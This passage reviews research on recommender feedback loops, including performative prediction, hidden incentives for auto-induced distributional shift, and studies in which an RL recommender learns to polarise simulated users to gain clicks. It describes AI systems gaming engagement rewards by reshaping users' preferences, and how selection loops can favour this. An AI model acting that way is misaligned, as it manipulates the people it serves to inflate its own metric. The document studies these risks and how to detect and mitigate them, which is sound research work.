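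*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) applies the standard names for these two changes to recommenders. Covariate shift is a change in who uses the service, as when inflammatory coverage attracts people with extreme views and drives moderates away. Concept shift is a change in what a given user clicks. The paper's example is the finding that exposure to a fake news story makes it seem more accurate, which presumably makes people more interested in similar stories later. A team watching the average click rate could see either change as an improvement.

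Following the same individuals over time helps to separate the two, but it leaves out people who never joined. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) studies how well a model trained on existing users can generalise to all potential users when both groups react to its predictions. In the worst case, the existing users make the predictions come true while the wider population does the opposite. If a feed is full of political fights, its data might show that the remaining users love them, but omit the people who avoid the app because of the fights.

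### Predictions that change what they predict

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues formalized the general problem in *Performative Prediction* (2020). A prediction is performative if it influences the outcome it forecasts. For example, a bank that expects an applicant to default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Predictions can also be self-defeating. In an example from *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a navigation app sends so many drivers along the route it predicts will be fastest that the route becomes congested.

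Ordinary supervised learning assumes that the data come from one fixed distribution. Perdomo and colleagues replace it with $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$, the distribution that results from deploying a model with parameters $\theta$. They then define the model's performative risk as its average loss $\ell$ on the data it brings about:

$$\text{PR}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta)}\left[\ell(Z;\theta)\right]$$

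The parameters appear twice in this formula, so a model can reduce its risk either by predicting the data better or by producing data that are easier to predict.

A very small feed is enough to show the difference. Its model learns one number, $t$, the predicted chance that a user will click on a certain topic. A higher prediction earns the topic a better position, and people click more on what they see first, so the true click rate is

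$$p = 0.2 + 0.5t$$

The engineers start with a prediction of 0.2, and users click at a rate of 0.3. After the engineers retrain on those clicks, the model predicts 0.3, and the click rate rises to 0.35. The next two rounds produce click rates of 0.375 and 0.3875, and the sequence approaches 0.4. At 0.4 the prediction equals the click rate, so retraining no longer changes the model.

Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable, meaning that it is the best model for the data that it produces itself:

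$$\theta_{\text{PS}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta_{\text{PS}})}\left[\ell(Z;\theta)\right]$$

A performatively optimal model is one with the lowest performative risk of all, once the data are allowed to change with the model:

$$\theta_{\text{PO}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta)}\left[\ell(Z;\theta)\right]$$

In the small feed these are different models. Score each user as 1 for a click and 0 for no click, and take the average squared difference from $t$:

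$$p(1-p) + (p-t)^2 = 0.20 + 0.1t$$

The term $p(1-p)$ measures how unpredictable individual clicks are, and it is largest when half of users click. The term $(p-t)^2$ measures the error in the predicted rate. At the stable point of 0.4, the predicted rate is exactly right, but individual clicks are hard to predict, and the total is 0.24. If the model predicts 0 instead, the topic sinks down the feed, and 20% of users still click on it. The total is then $0.16 + 0.04 = 0.20$, which is a better score despite the less accurate prediction, because individual clicks are easier to predict when only 20% of users click.

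Retraining would never find that solution, because each round fits the clicks that the last model produced and never compares them with the clicks that a different model would have produced. The process settles into a loop. Changing where it settles requires judging predictions by what happens after deployment, either by knowing how users respond or by trying several values of $t$. A reinforcement-learning agent with a long enough horizon could do this, and so could a product team running A/B tests. Perdomo and colleagues note that any performative prediction problem can be recast as a reinforcement-learning or bandit problem.

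The direction of steering depends on the score. A prediction of 0 scores best on accuracy here, but a team that wanted clicks would set $t$ to 1 and get a click rate of 70%.

The importance of the gap between settling and steering depends on how strongly users react. The table repeats the calculation for three strengths of reaction.

| True click rate | Where retraining settles | Cost there | Best prediction | Lowest cost |
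|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.2 + 0.1t$ | 0.222 | 0.173 | 0.1875 | 0.172 |
| $0.2 + 0.5t$ | 0.4 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.20 |
| $0.2 + 0.6t$ | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 or 1 | 0.20 |

With a weak reaction, retraining does almost as well as possible. This fits a theorem of Perdomo and colleagues, by which stable and optimal models must be close together if the data respond weakly enough and the loss is well behaved. With the strongest reaction in the table, retraining settles on the worst available prediction, since every other value of $t$ gives a loss below 0.25. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives a similar example, in which methods for finding a stable point converge to a maximum of the performative risk. A feed whose model has stopped changing may therefore be far from optimal, even by its own measure.

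### When retraining settles down

Perdomo and colleagues also proved when repeated retraining converges to a single stable point. The condition is

$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the sensitivity of the data, meaning how far the distribution can move per unit of change in the model's parameters. $\gamma$ measures how sharply the loss curves upwards, which determines how quickly it rises as the parameters move away from their best values. $\beta$ limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change when the parameters or the data change. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$. In the small feed, $\varepsilon$ is 0.5 and both $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are 2, so the distance to the stable point of 0.4 halves each round.

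Suppose instead that users resent being pushed, and their click rate is $1 - t$. Now $\varepsilon$ is 1, and the condition fails. A prediction of 0.2 leads to a click rate of 0.8, a prediction of 0.8 leads to one of 0.2, and the model swings between the two predictions forever. Keeping old data can help. If the engineers pool equal amounts of data from those two rounds, the model predicts 0.5, users click half the time, and the swinging stops. Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024), in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, proved that retraining methods that use data from earlier rounds converge for a broader class of problems.

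It is hard to say whether a real feed meets the condition. Nobody outside the platforms has measured $\varepsilon$ for one, and the losses of large neural networks don't generally curve upwards in the way the theorem requires. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) partly avoids the second problem by letting the data depend on the model's predictions instead of its parameters.

The theory also assumes that deploying the same model twice produces the same data both times. This is reasonable for a change in an item's position on the screen, which affects clicks only while it lasts. But a user whose tastes have shifted after six months of a feed would react differently if the company brought the old model back. Simulations can include such lasting effects, but the researcher has to decide how they work.

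### Early simulations of the loop

*Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (Krauth, Wang and Jordan, 2022) describes how a feedback loop can make a recommender wrong about its users even if nobody's tastes change. One user likes drama and horror films, and another likes drama and science fiction. By chance, the system starts by recommending a drama to each. Both rate it highly, so the system recommends more dramas, and both rate those highly too. The system infers that the two have the same taste because, although every rating was honest, it never recommended the horror or science fiction films that would have revealed the difference.

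Chaney and colleagues measured this effect in simulated communities of 100 users. At each step, ten new items appeared and every user picked one, guided by the order of the recommendations and by a fairly good idea of their own preferences, which never changed. The researchers compared four ordinary recommenders with one that recommended at random and an ideal one that had exact information about how much each user would enjoy each item.

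In one version, they trained each recommender once, after 50 steps, and watched what happened for 50 more. In the other, they began training after ten steps and retrained at every step from then on. To measure homogenisation, meaning that users' behaviour becomes more alike, they paired each user with the most similar other user and calculated the share of the pair's combined items that both had chosen. They compared this with the overlap under ideal recommendations, since people with similar tastes should choose some of the same items.

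When the recommender was trained only once, users became slightly too similar, then drifted back to the ideal level. With repeated retraining, all four ordinary recommenders made users more alike than their preferences justified, and this excess similarity kept growing without making users better off. Users who benefited less also tended to be more homogenised. Across the whole community, recommending popular items had the strongest homogenising effect of the four, and matching items to users by their attributes had the weakest.

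Because preferences were fixed, these results come entirely from what the systems showed and learned. They say nothing about whether feeds change tastes.

In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019) study a user whose interests change. They use "echo chamber" for the effect of repeated exposure on the user's interest and "filter bubble" for the system's selection of limited content, though people often use the two terms interchangeably. They call an interest degenerate if it eventually moves arbitrarily far from where it began.

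In the main simulation, the system chose five items at a time from a pool of 100, for 5,000 steps. Clicking an item changed the user's interest in it by a small amount specific to that item, and ignoring it changed that interest by the same amount in the opposite direction. Where clicks increased interest, the added interest led to more clicks. Under every system except random recommendation, both the user's strongest interests and the items served quickly narrowed to about five.

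A recommender with perfect information about the user's current interests drove them to extremes faster than two bandit algorithms that had to learn those interests by trial and error. Interests drifted most slowly under random recommendation, but they still drifted. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the recommender only speeds up or slows down a process that depends on how the user responds.

The outcome therefore depends on what the model assumes about users, and its assumption is rather extreme, because nobody gets bored of the five items even after 5,000 rounds. *Existence conditions for hidden feedback loops in online recommender systems* (2021) used a similar approach but let a user's interest in something occasionally restart, which limited the loop. The restart rate still has to be estimated from real behaviour.

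### Does the loop narrow what people consume?

Later simulations use real purchase and listening histories, and their results are less clear-cut. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025) used Amazon purchases and found that the loop made each person's consumption more diverse but concentrated total demand on a few popular items. This can happen if a recommender suggests the same set of new items to everyone.

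Four months later the group revised half of that conclusion. In *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026), Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues used data from Amazon and the music service Last.fm to simulate two years of daily choices with eight recommenders, retrained monthly. They varied how often users followed the recommender, from never to always. By the end, users who relied on it more had generally spread their choices more evenly, especially on Last.fm. But within each group, individual diversity fell month after month under every recommender. How much a group relied on the recommender mostly affected its initial diversity and had little effect on how that diversity declined.

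Barlacchi and colleagues attribute the decline to the feedback loop, but the decline was similar at every level of reliance on the recommender, which suggests that recommendations were not the main cause. When a simulated user chose without the recommender, 40% of the options were things that person had often bought and another 40% were current bestsellers. The decline may largely reflect these habits, which the researchers built into the model.

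The evidence for collective narrowing is stronger because, at least on Amazon, the narrowing increased as users relied more on the recommender. With one algorithm, a standard measure of inequality between products (0 if all sell equally, near 1 if a few get all the sales) rose from 0.71 when nobody followed the recommendations to 0.95 when everyone always did. Three of the eight algorithms more than doubled the overlap between users' purchases. On Last.fm, overlap rose by at most about 15%. One simple algorithm, which recommends items similar to those a user already likes, slightly reduced overlap there and brought new listeners to obscure artists.

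So the effect of a feedback loop on diversity depends on the algorithm, the catalogue and how researchers define diversity. Shopping and music also differ from a newsfeed, where most items are new and people rarely choose the same one twice.

### Breaking the loop

The simplest remedy is to show some items at random. Random choices don't depend on earlier data, so the reactions to them form a fair sample, but a fully random feed would be close to useless. Krauth and colleagues propose keeping the normal recommendations and changing the training. Their algorithm, CAFL, reweights each rating in the training loss using the probability that the system would have recommended that item, given the data it had collected so far. In simulations, this improved predictions more than earlier corrections did, and it could also reduce homogenisation. Chaney and colleagues got a similar result from a preliminary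 test of weighting.

Causal correction of this kind removes sampling bias but assumes that users have stable preferences to estimate. It would not help the small feed with the click rate of $0.2 + 0.5t$. That feed shows its topic to everyone and records every reaction, so no data are missing, yet retraining still moves it to 0.4.

The other approach is exploration, which companies have trouble justifying because showing users items of uncertain appeal lowers engagement immediately, while the benefits come later. An ordinary A/B test also misses part of the benefit, because if exploration turns an obscure video into a hit, users in the comparison group see it too.

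In *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2023) at Google got around this on a short-video platform with billions of users. They divided the videos as well as the users, so that each group of users saw only its own share of the videos. One group's feed reserved some slots for new and little-seen videos. Once a video had collected enough positive reactions, it had to compete normally. The exploring group then had 119% more videos than the other group that gained another 100 positive reactions within a week. Over three months, the numbers of videos reaching 10,000, a million and ten million positive reactions each rose by roughly 50%. Part of the growth came from creators, who made more successful videos in the exploring group.

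In a separate four-week test, Su and colleagues hid a random part of the catalogue from some users. The number of people who used the platform and were predicted to be satisfied fell, and the drop grew over time. They infer that enlarging the pool of discoverable videos would raise that number, which is plausible, but the test only made the pool smaller.

They also tried a more selective form of exploration called a neural linear bandit. For each video, the model estimates the chance that the user will finish it and how uncertain that estimate is, then draws a score at random from the plausible range. A video with little history has a wide range, so it sometimes gets a score high enough to be shown. Over six weeks, users of this system reacted positively to 1.25% more topics than users of the normal system, and the number of satisfied daily users rose. This is field evidence that exploration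 slightly widens the range of topics people engage with.

*PIE* (2023) reports an A/B test on another large recommender that separated two possible benefits of exploratory items: users may enjoy them, and the system may learn from users' reactions. Showing the items without training on the reactions raised the number of strong connections between users and creators by 0.55%. Training on exploration data without showing such items made no clear difference. Doing both raised the number by 3.50%, much more than the sum of the two separate effects, probably because discovering a new interest is more valuable when the feed can then recommend more items that match it.

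Exploration can backfire when tastes are unstable. Jiang and colleagues found that adding a little noise to their perfectly informed system made interests degenerate faster, because chance exposures uncovered items that attracted the user more strongly. Adding more noise slowed the degeneration again. They got the best results by combining continual exploration with a steadily growing supply of new items, which avoided the need to keep repeating any item. In *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025), a simulated platform made a random recommendation every 18 steps, and the opinions of users who kept clicking shifted abruptly towards each random recommendation. Users who had already stopped clicking to protect their original opinion were unaffected.

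Exploration also reveals how users respond to the feed itself. Rodemann and colleagues prove that there is a trade-off between changing the world through predictions and learning from it, but a platform that accepts this trade-off can still learn a great deal. If the engineers of the small feed tried several values of $t$ at random, they would soon discover the rule $0.2 + 0.5t$. They could use it to understand why their model had drifted to 0.4, or to choose the click rate they wanted their users to have.

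## When does a feed gain by changing its users?

Imagine a feed with one slot to fill and two kinds of news to put in it. Users click on dry news with probability 0.4, however often they see it. They click on sensational news with probability 0.3 at first, but every showing adds 0.1 to that, up to a limit of 0.8. Over ten visits, a feed that shows only dry news gets an average of 4.0 clicks from each user. A feed that shows only sensational news gets

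$$0.3 + 0.4 + 0.5 + 0.6 + 0.7 + (5 \times 0.8) = 6.5$$

The sensational feed starts out behind, so the winner depends on how many visits the system counts.

| Visits counted | Clicks from dry news | Clicks from sensational news |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 4.0 | 6.5 |

A system that counts clicks over at least four visits does best by showing sensational news from the start. If the visits go on indefinitely and the system discounts later clicks, this strategy is still best when the discount factor is above about 0.51, so a click needs to count only slightly more than half as much as one on the previous visit.

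A myopic system shows dry news because its click probability is 0.4, compared with 0.3 for sensational news, and it keeps doing so until something disturbs it. If random exploration puts sensational news in the slot twice, its click probability rises to 0.5. Sensational news is then the better immediate choice, and the myopic system shows it from then on.

Both systems end up with a user who clicks on sensational news 80% of the time. The far-sighted system had an incentive to change the user, because the later gain in clicks would exceed the tenth of a click it gave up on the first visit. The myopic system never gave up clicks to change the user, so its case is only drift: the user changed by accident and the system adapted.

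We can tell the two systems apart by considering what each would do if the click probability for sensational news stayed at 0.3 forever. The far-sighted system would show dry news first instead, while the myopic system's first choice wouldn't change. The remedies also differ. Fewer random showings would prevent the drift but wouldn't affect the far-sighted system, which doesn't rely on them. Cutting the far-sighted system's horizon to two visits would remove its incentive to change users, but it could still drift.

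### Present, revealed and pursued

Krueger and colleagues introduced the term auto-induced distributional shift for a change in a system's input data that the system's own behaviour causes. Such a shift can be good, as when a working collision alarm reduces the number of near-crashes in the data it later receives. It is a problem when a system can improve its score by causing a shift that its designers didn't want. For instance, a recommender scored on accuracy could drive away users who are hard to predict.

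They distinguish three things that people often run together when they say a system "has an incentive":

- An incentive is present if the behaviour would improve the system's score.
- It is revealed if the learner would come to show the behaviour more often than chance, given enough capacity and training.
- It is pursued if the learner actually does it.

An incentive is hidden if it is present but not revealed. In the toy case, the incentive to push sensational news is present for both systems, since extra clicks are available to both. It is hidden from the myopic system because that system's horizon is short. A long horizon reveals it to the other system, which may still fail to pursue it if it has too little data to learn that the click rate rises.

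Engineers often hide incentives without realising it, for example by training a model offline on a fixed log. A later, innocent-looking change to the training process could reveal them. Hiding an incentive also doesn't stop the behaviour from happening by chance. Krueger and colleagues still think it is often better for a system to have no incentive to change people's preferences than to have an incentive to preserve them, because good arguments and evidence also change people's minds.

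### Testing whether a myopic learner stays myopic

A recommender that doesn't manipulate anyone may just be too weak to work out how. Krueger and colleagues therefore built two "unit tests" so simple that any learner should pursue the incentive if it is revealed to them.

In the supervised test, a learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers. Both average zero, so zero is the best prediction for each. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other becomes perfectly predictable at the next step. Predicting 0.5 instead of 0 adds 0.25 to the expected squared error now and reduces the error later. A learner fails the test to the extent that it increases its error now to reduce it later.

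The RL test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move.

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always adds half a point to the reward at the present step and subtracts a full point at the next. An agent that always cooperates averages 0, and one that always defects averages −0.5. The researchers set the discount factor to zero, so the agent should defect. They count cooperation as failure because, like opening with sensational news in the toy case, it gives up a little reward now to get more later from a changed situation.

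Ordinary learning algorithms passed both tests almost every time. The researchers then added an outer loop called population-based training, which trains many learners side by side. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst-scoring fifth of the learners with copies of the best-scoring fifth and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. Each learner was as myopic as before and was scored the same way, but large populations now often failed. Failures were more common when the outer loop selected more frequently.

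This is partly because the outer loop evaluates learners after several steps, when earlier sacrifices have already raised their rewards. But some populations failed even when selection happened at every step. Krueger and colleagues suggest that a learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated just before, so it is already receiving the bonus and looks like a better learner than it is.

This second mechanism doesn't need an outer loop. Q-learning, an RL method that estimates the value of each action from experience, still mostly cooperated in 10 of 30 runs with a discount factor of zero. The agent usually repeated its last move, so its experience of cooperating came mainly from steps that followed cooperation, and its experience of defecting from steps that followed defection. Cooperation therefore looked about as good as defection, though it was worse at any given step. The researchers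 got this result only by biasing the starting conditions; otherwise the agent always defected. Still, a click predictor trained on a feed's log could make the same error if sensational posts mostly go to people who have already acquired a taste for them.

### How an outer loop restores the long view

Suppose a company tests two myopic rankers on separate groups of users from the toy case. Ranker A has accurate estimates and shows dry news. Ranker B initially overrates sensational news and is slow to correct its estimate. By the time it has enough data to detect the error, its users' tastes have changed and the estimate is no longer too high.

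B is the worse ranker on the first visit, with 0.3 clicks per user against A's 0.4. The horizon that matters is the length of the test, because the company would pick A after two visits but B after four. After ten visits, B would lead by 6.5 total clicks per user to 4.0. The company would then give B to everyone, perhaps believing it had just found a more accurate model.

Longer A/B tests, with the year-long comparison groups that Moehring and colleagues recommend, would help a company notice slow harm. But a company that used them only to find the version with the most clicks would also be selecting for slow influence on users.

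*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) raises the same possibility for real platforms, where repeated training, retraining and tuning of short-term models might push them towards whatever long-term influence is most profitable. Nobody outside the companies has measured how strong any such push is. A product team compares far fewer versions than a simulated population contains, which should weaken it, but the team's comparisons run for weeks, which may strengthen it.

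### A simulated news site

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a recommender for news articles, with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step, a user arrives, the recommender picks an article for the top position, and the user clicks on something. Users of that type then become more likely to return, in proportion to their interest in the top article, and their interest in its topic grows relative to their other interests.

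The recommender was a small neural network trained by supervised learning to predict clicks. The researchers trained 20 of these networks at a time, with and without population-based training, and repeated the comparison in 20 trials. In population-based training, an outer loop selected networks for accuracy every ten steps.

With the outer loop, predictions became accurate sooner. The mix of users and their interests also changed faster, and interests changed more overall. The user base typically collapsed to a single type within a few hundred steps, which makes prediction easier.

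A recommender might shift users more simply because it is more accurate, so the researchers compared learners at equal accuracy. The outer loop produced more shift than ordinary training only among learners that were more than 60% accurate. Below that level, it produced less. Apparently only fairly capable learners could exploit the incentive. If that holds for real systems, testing a weak model could give false reassurance about a stronger one.

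The results held only when the initial mix of users was roughly even and the user base changed faster than individual interests did. The researchers stress that some shift is built into this environment. They tested whether the outer loop increases it.

### Context swapping

Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called context swapping, in which the learners rotate through separate copies of the environment. A learner that gives up reward now for more later moves to another copy before the later reward arrives, and the next learner receives it. In the toy case, ranker B would spend its first visits getting users interested in sensational news, and ranker A would then serve those users. B would get no credit for the change, so the change would not make the outer loop more likely to select B.

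This worked in both unit tests, reducing failures to nearly the level of ordinary training. It also kept Q-learning from cooperating most of the time in any run. The main exception was small populations with very frequent selection, where learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

On the simulated news site, swapping didn't noticeably reduce the shift under population-based training, and without that outer loop it mostly made learning harder. Krueger and colleagues think the method doesn't suit this environment because its copies diverge, so a recommender that has learned one set of users is moved to users with different tastes. A platform that rotated its test groups among rankers could have the same problem, since the groups would differ most where the rankers had changed them.

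### Tracing the path from a post to a later click

Simulations show what a particular learner does. Causal influence diagrams help answer the more basic question of whether an incentive is possible at all. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) describes a diagram with three kinds of node: decisions the system makes, utilities its designers train it to increase, and structure nodes, which represent everything else that matters. An arrow into a decision shows what the system knows when it decides. Any other arrow means that one thing affects another.

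One of their examples is a system that chooses posts to maximise clicks. The posts affect clicks directly, because some are more interesting than others. They also affect clicks by a second route:

$$\text{posts shown} \;\to\; \text{user's opinion} \;\to\; \text{clicks}$$

The designers want the system to use the direct route. The second route gives it what Everitt and colleagues call an instrumental control incentive, meaning that it may be able to raise its utility by influencing the user's opinion. This incentive is possible exactly when such a path exists, but whether the system actually has it depends on the numbers in the model. In the toy case, the path would still exist if sensational news made people click less, but no system would gain by using it.

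*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023) applies these diagrams to feeds that plan ahead. It begins with two students, Alice and Bob, who have each clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, while Bob clicked because his friends were in the cover photos. The recommender has identical records for the two, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about national politics. An accurate diagram therefore needs a node for what users want and believe, even though the system never observes it.

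What people read can also change what they want and believe, so there is an arrow from each recommendation to the user's later opinions. Those opinions affect the user's reaction to the next recommendation, and the reaction determines the reward. User tampering can increase the reward through this path. Kasirzadeh and Evans call tampering "learnable" if the system can gain reward by using the path. They say a system "exploits" tampering if, in at least one situation, its policy differs from the one the same training would have produced in a world where recommendations couldn't affect preferences.

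That second definition is useful but a little too broad. The myopic system in the toy case meets it, because it recommends sensational news after two accidental showings and wouldn't if tastes were fixed. Separating an incentive from drift requires comparing choices made before the user has changed.

Even a feed with a short horizon can gain by changing its users. A frightening headline can change a reader's mood, and the changed mood can produce a click, all within a single step. Carroll and colleagues suggest in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* that such one-step incentives may partly explain the spread of clickbait and angry posts, which platforms have had to demote manually. They acknowledge that other causes, such as what people choose to produce and share, could explain much of it.

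Diagrams have a weakness too, because someone has to choose the nodes. A person's beliefs, moods and tastes aren't neatly separated, and a trained system may not represent them separately either.

### A recommender that learned to polarise

Kasirzadeh and Evans then tested whether an RL agent would find the tampering path and use it. Their simulated feed makes 30 recommendations to each user, choosing each time between a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source. A click is worth one point. There are five types of user, with these starting probabilities of clicking:

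| User | Left-wing source | Centrist source | Right-wing source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Moderate left | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| Centrist | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Moderate right | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.3 |
| Strong right | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Users on the left or right react against posts from the other side, while centrists don't change. Each time a left-wing user sees a right-wing post, their probability of clicking on left-wing posts goes up by some factor, to a maximum of 0.75, and the reverse holds for right-wing users. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this on studies in which people who saw a lot of opposing political content sometimes became more polarised.

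Tampering could increase a feed's total clicks. Suppose each right-wing post shown to a strong-left user raises their probability of clicking on left-wing posts by a tenth, up to a maximum of 0.75. A feed that shows this user only left-wing posts gets 12 clicks on average from 30 recommendations. A feed that starts with seven right-wing posts gets only 0.7 clicks from those, but the click probability then reaches its maximum, and the remaining 23 posts, all left-wing, get 17.25. The total is just under 18.

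The agent had none of this information. It observed only how many posts from each source it had shown and how many the user had clicked. Trained by Q-learning with a discount factor of 0.999, it learned a three-phase strategy. With left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session showing centrist and left-wing posts to infer what kind of user it had. In the second quarter it showed mainly right-wing posts, which these users rarely clicked. It then spent the second half collecting clicks with left-wing posts.

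Right-wing users got the same treatment with the sides reversed. The agent showed centrists the centrist posts they already liked, because provoking them wouldn't have increased its reward. It used the same strategy when the researchers tested it on types of user that weren't in its training, including some with more extreme views.

The researchers also built a crude alternative policy that recommended at random for the first third of the session and then stuck with the source that had done best. It earned a similar reward. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying, because the agent kept converging on tampering across several rounds of retraining even though a similarly rewarding policy was available. But the similar reward also suggests that a company could give up tampering without losing much reward. The comparison isn't clean, because ten random recommendations include about three from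 the opposing side, so the alternative also polarises people by accident.

The experiment used plain Q-learning instead of the deep-learning versions that large systems use because, in a problem this small, plain Q-learning provably converges towards the best policy. The result therefore shows that tampering was the best policy in this world and that a standard method found it. It does not show whether a large neural network would find a similar strategy in a messier world.

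### Why fixes for reward tampering don't carry over

An older line of research covers reward tampering, in which an agent raises its reward by interfering with the process that produces it. A recommender's reward depends on the user's reaction, so changing the user can look like reward tampering. If it were, designers could use existing solutions.

Kasirzadeh and Evans argue that when a feed changes its users, it alters its environment, not its reward function. In their feed, a click is always worth one point, but the agent changes how likely users are to click. They call this transition tampering.

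The distinction matters in practice because several proposed fixes for reward tampering assume that the correct reward function doesn't change, and that the agent could gain by corrupting its own estimate of it. To remove that gain, the fixes require that the correct reward function, which is hidden from the agent, has no effect on what the agent observes next. In a feed, what's hidden is what the user wants, and the next observation is whether the user clicks. Breaking the link between them would mean withholding from the recommender any record of how its past recommendations went, which would leave it unable to learn.

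Another fix could in principle be applied to newsfeeds. The designers would model the user's preferences at the start, then reward the system for the clicks this model predicts rather than for actual clicks. The system would no longer gain by changing the user. But if someone became interested in politics independently of the feed, it would keep selecting posts for their old interests. Updating the model from their clicks would solve that problem but restore the incentive to change them, because the system can influence those clicks.

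Researchers lack a way to tell changes that the feed caused from changes that would have happened anyway. Kasirzadeh and Evans have shown that a particular set of borrowed fixes won't work, but methods designed for feeds, such as penalties on preference shifts and path-specific objectives, may still work.

### What the simulations take for granted

In each of these simulated worlds, the researchers made users changeable and made at least some of the changes profitable.

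In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022), a feed gains by making its users more predictable. Users gradually adopt preferences that will be easier for the feed to satisfy, and at two points in the range of possible tastes their choices become less random, so a recommender can serve them better. An RL policy drove users to one region of that range and got an engagement score of 7.49. A myopic policy pushed them less strongly in the same direction and scored 5.71. When the same recommendations were scored by users' original tastes, the myopic policy got 1.99 and the RL policy got −0.08, so the feed with the highest engagement had almost no value by the tastes its users started with.

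Carroll and colleagues say that they chose a setup in which an RL system would act on its incentive to change users, and that not all real settings will be like that.

| Simulation | How users change | Why the change pays |
|---|---|---|
| Krueger and colleagues | Interest in the top article's topic always grows, and interested users return more | A narrower audience is easier to predict |
| Kasirzadeh and Evans | Opposing posts make partisans click more on their own side | Partisans then click up to 75% of the time |
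| Carroll and colleagues | Users adopt tastes that they expect the feed to satisfy | Some tastes make choices less random |

These results depend on how users are assumed to behave. The partisans in the polarisation study never close the app, even during a run of posts they dislike. About eight such posts change them, whereas the studies that inspired the simulation involved a high volume of opposing content. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* simulates a feed that keeps pushing content at odds with the user's original opinion. Users who click at a fixed rate always end up furthest from where they started. Users who click less and less return to their original opinion, and users who cut back only when they notice they have moved too far stay within the limit they set themselves. This pattern held at every value tested for one of the model's main parameters.

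The simulations support the claim that ordinary training methods can learn to change users if recommendations are able to change them and the change increases reward within the period over which something selects for it. The Q-learning agent learned its three-phase strategy without anyone programming it in. But no simulation can establish that real users are this easy to change, or that real platforms would profit from changing them.

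The conditional claim helps narrow down which real feeds have an incentive to change their users. ByteDance's Monolith and X's ranker are myopic, so they gain nothing from a change that brings a benefit only tomorrow, though both they and the staff who tune them can still drift. YouTube's REINFORCE policy and Pinterest's ranking have horizons of hours at most, so they could gain by changing someone's mood or getting them absorbed in a topic for the evening, but would gain very little from a shift in political outlook that takes months. Lasting changes in belief are therefore more likely to come from the companies' slower loops of testing and selection.

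A shorter horizon isn't always safer. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows that rewarding a system over a long enough horizon will, under weak conditions, always create incentives to influence people, but that shortening the horizon can create different ones. In the paper's main example, a system can expose a man called Bob to conspiracy theories. He hates the first exposure, so the system loses 100 points, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who values each further exposure at 100 points. With any horizon longer than two steps, the system's best policy is to convert Bob and keep exposing him.

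They add that the mathematics alone can't show whether the influence is bad, because the same numbers could describe someone who hates their first piano lesson and loves the rest. Bob's views on what the system should do change after he is influenced, and no policy is best by both his earlier and later standards.

### What would show it in a deployed feed

To show that a real feed has an incentive to change its users and acts on it, researchers would need evidence of three things. The first is that recommendations change what people want or believe, and don't just reveal it to the system. The second is that this change increases later reward. The third is that the system makes those recommendations because of that effect.

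The last link is the hardest, because exploring can look the same from outside as changing the user. A recommender that shows someone a post they are unlikely to click may be giving up a click to learn about them or to change them. The two should be easier to distinguish once the system can predict the user's clicks well, because exploring then has little benefit. The far-sighted system in the toy case is given every click probability from the start, yet it still opens with sensational news.

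*Inferring trust in recommendation systems from brain, behavioural, and physiological data* (2025) offers some laboratory evidence for the first link. Participants rated songs after a recommender had indicated whether they would like them. The researchers set the recommender to be right 80%, 50% or 20% of the time. Its cues shifted people's ratings, especially when they trusted it, and they began to tell good systems from bad within ten trials. When the system was usually wrong, a model fitted to the experiment suggested that people came to expect more from songs it said they would dislike. The experiment differs greatly from a feed, which rarely tells users what they will enjoy, and a rating given on the spot may not last.

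*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) analyses the most relevant field experiment, which took place on one of China's largest short-video platforms. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded short videos telling viewers that it was late and they should sleep. For about a week in 2022, the platform raised the ranking scores of these videos between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random 10% of users. The boost stopped for each user once one of the videos had appeared, so it changed at most one video in a daily feed of about 400.

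In a sample of 200,000 people, about 18% of the treated group and 2% of the control group received a reminder. The campaign did not work as intended. The treated group used the app 14.75% more at night during the campaign and 2.18% more overall, and their night-time use was still 3.6% higher eight weeks after it ended. Treated users who never opened the app at night showed no effect, which suggests that the experiment itself worked as intended.

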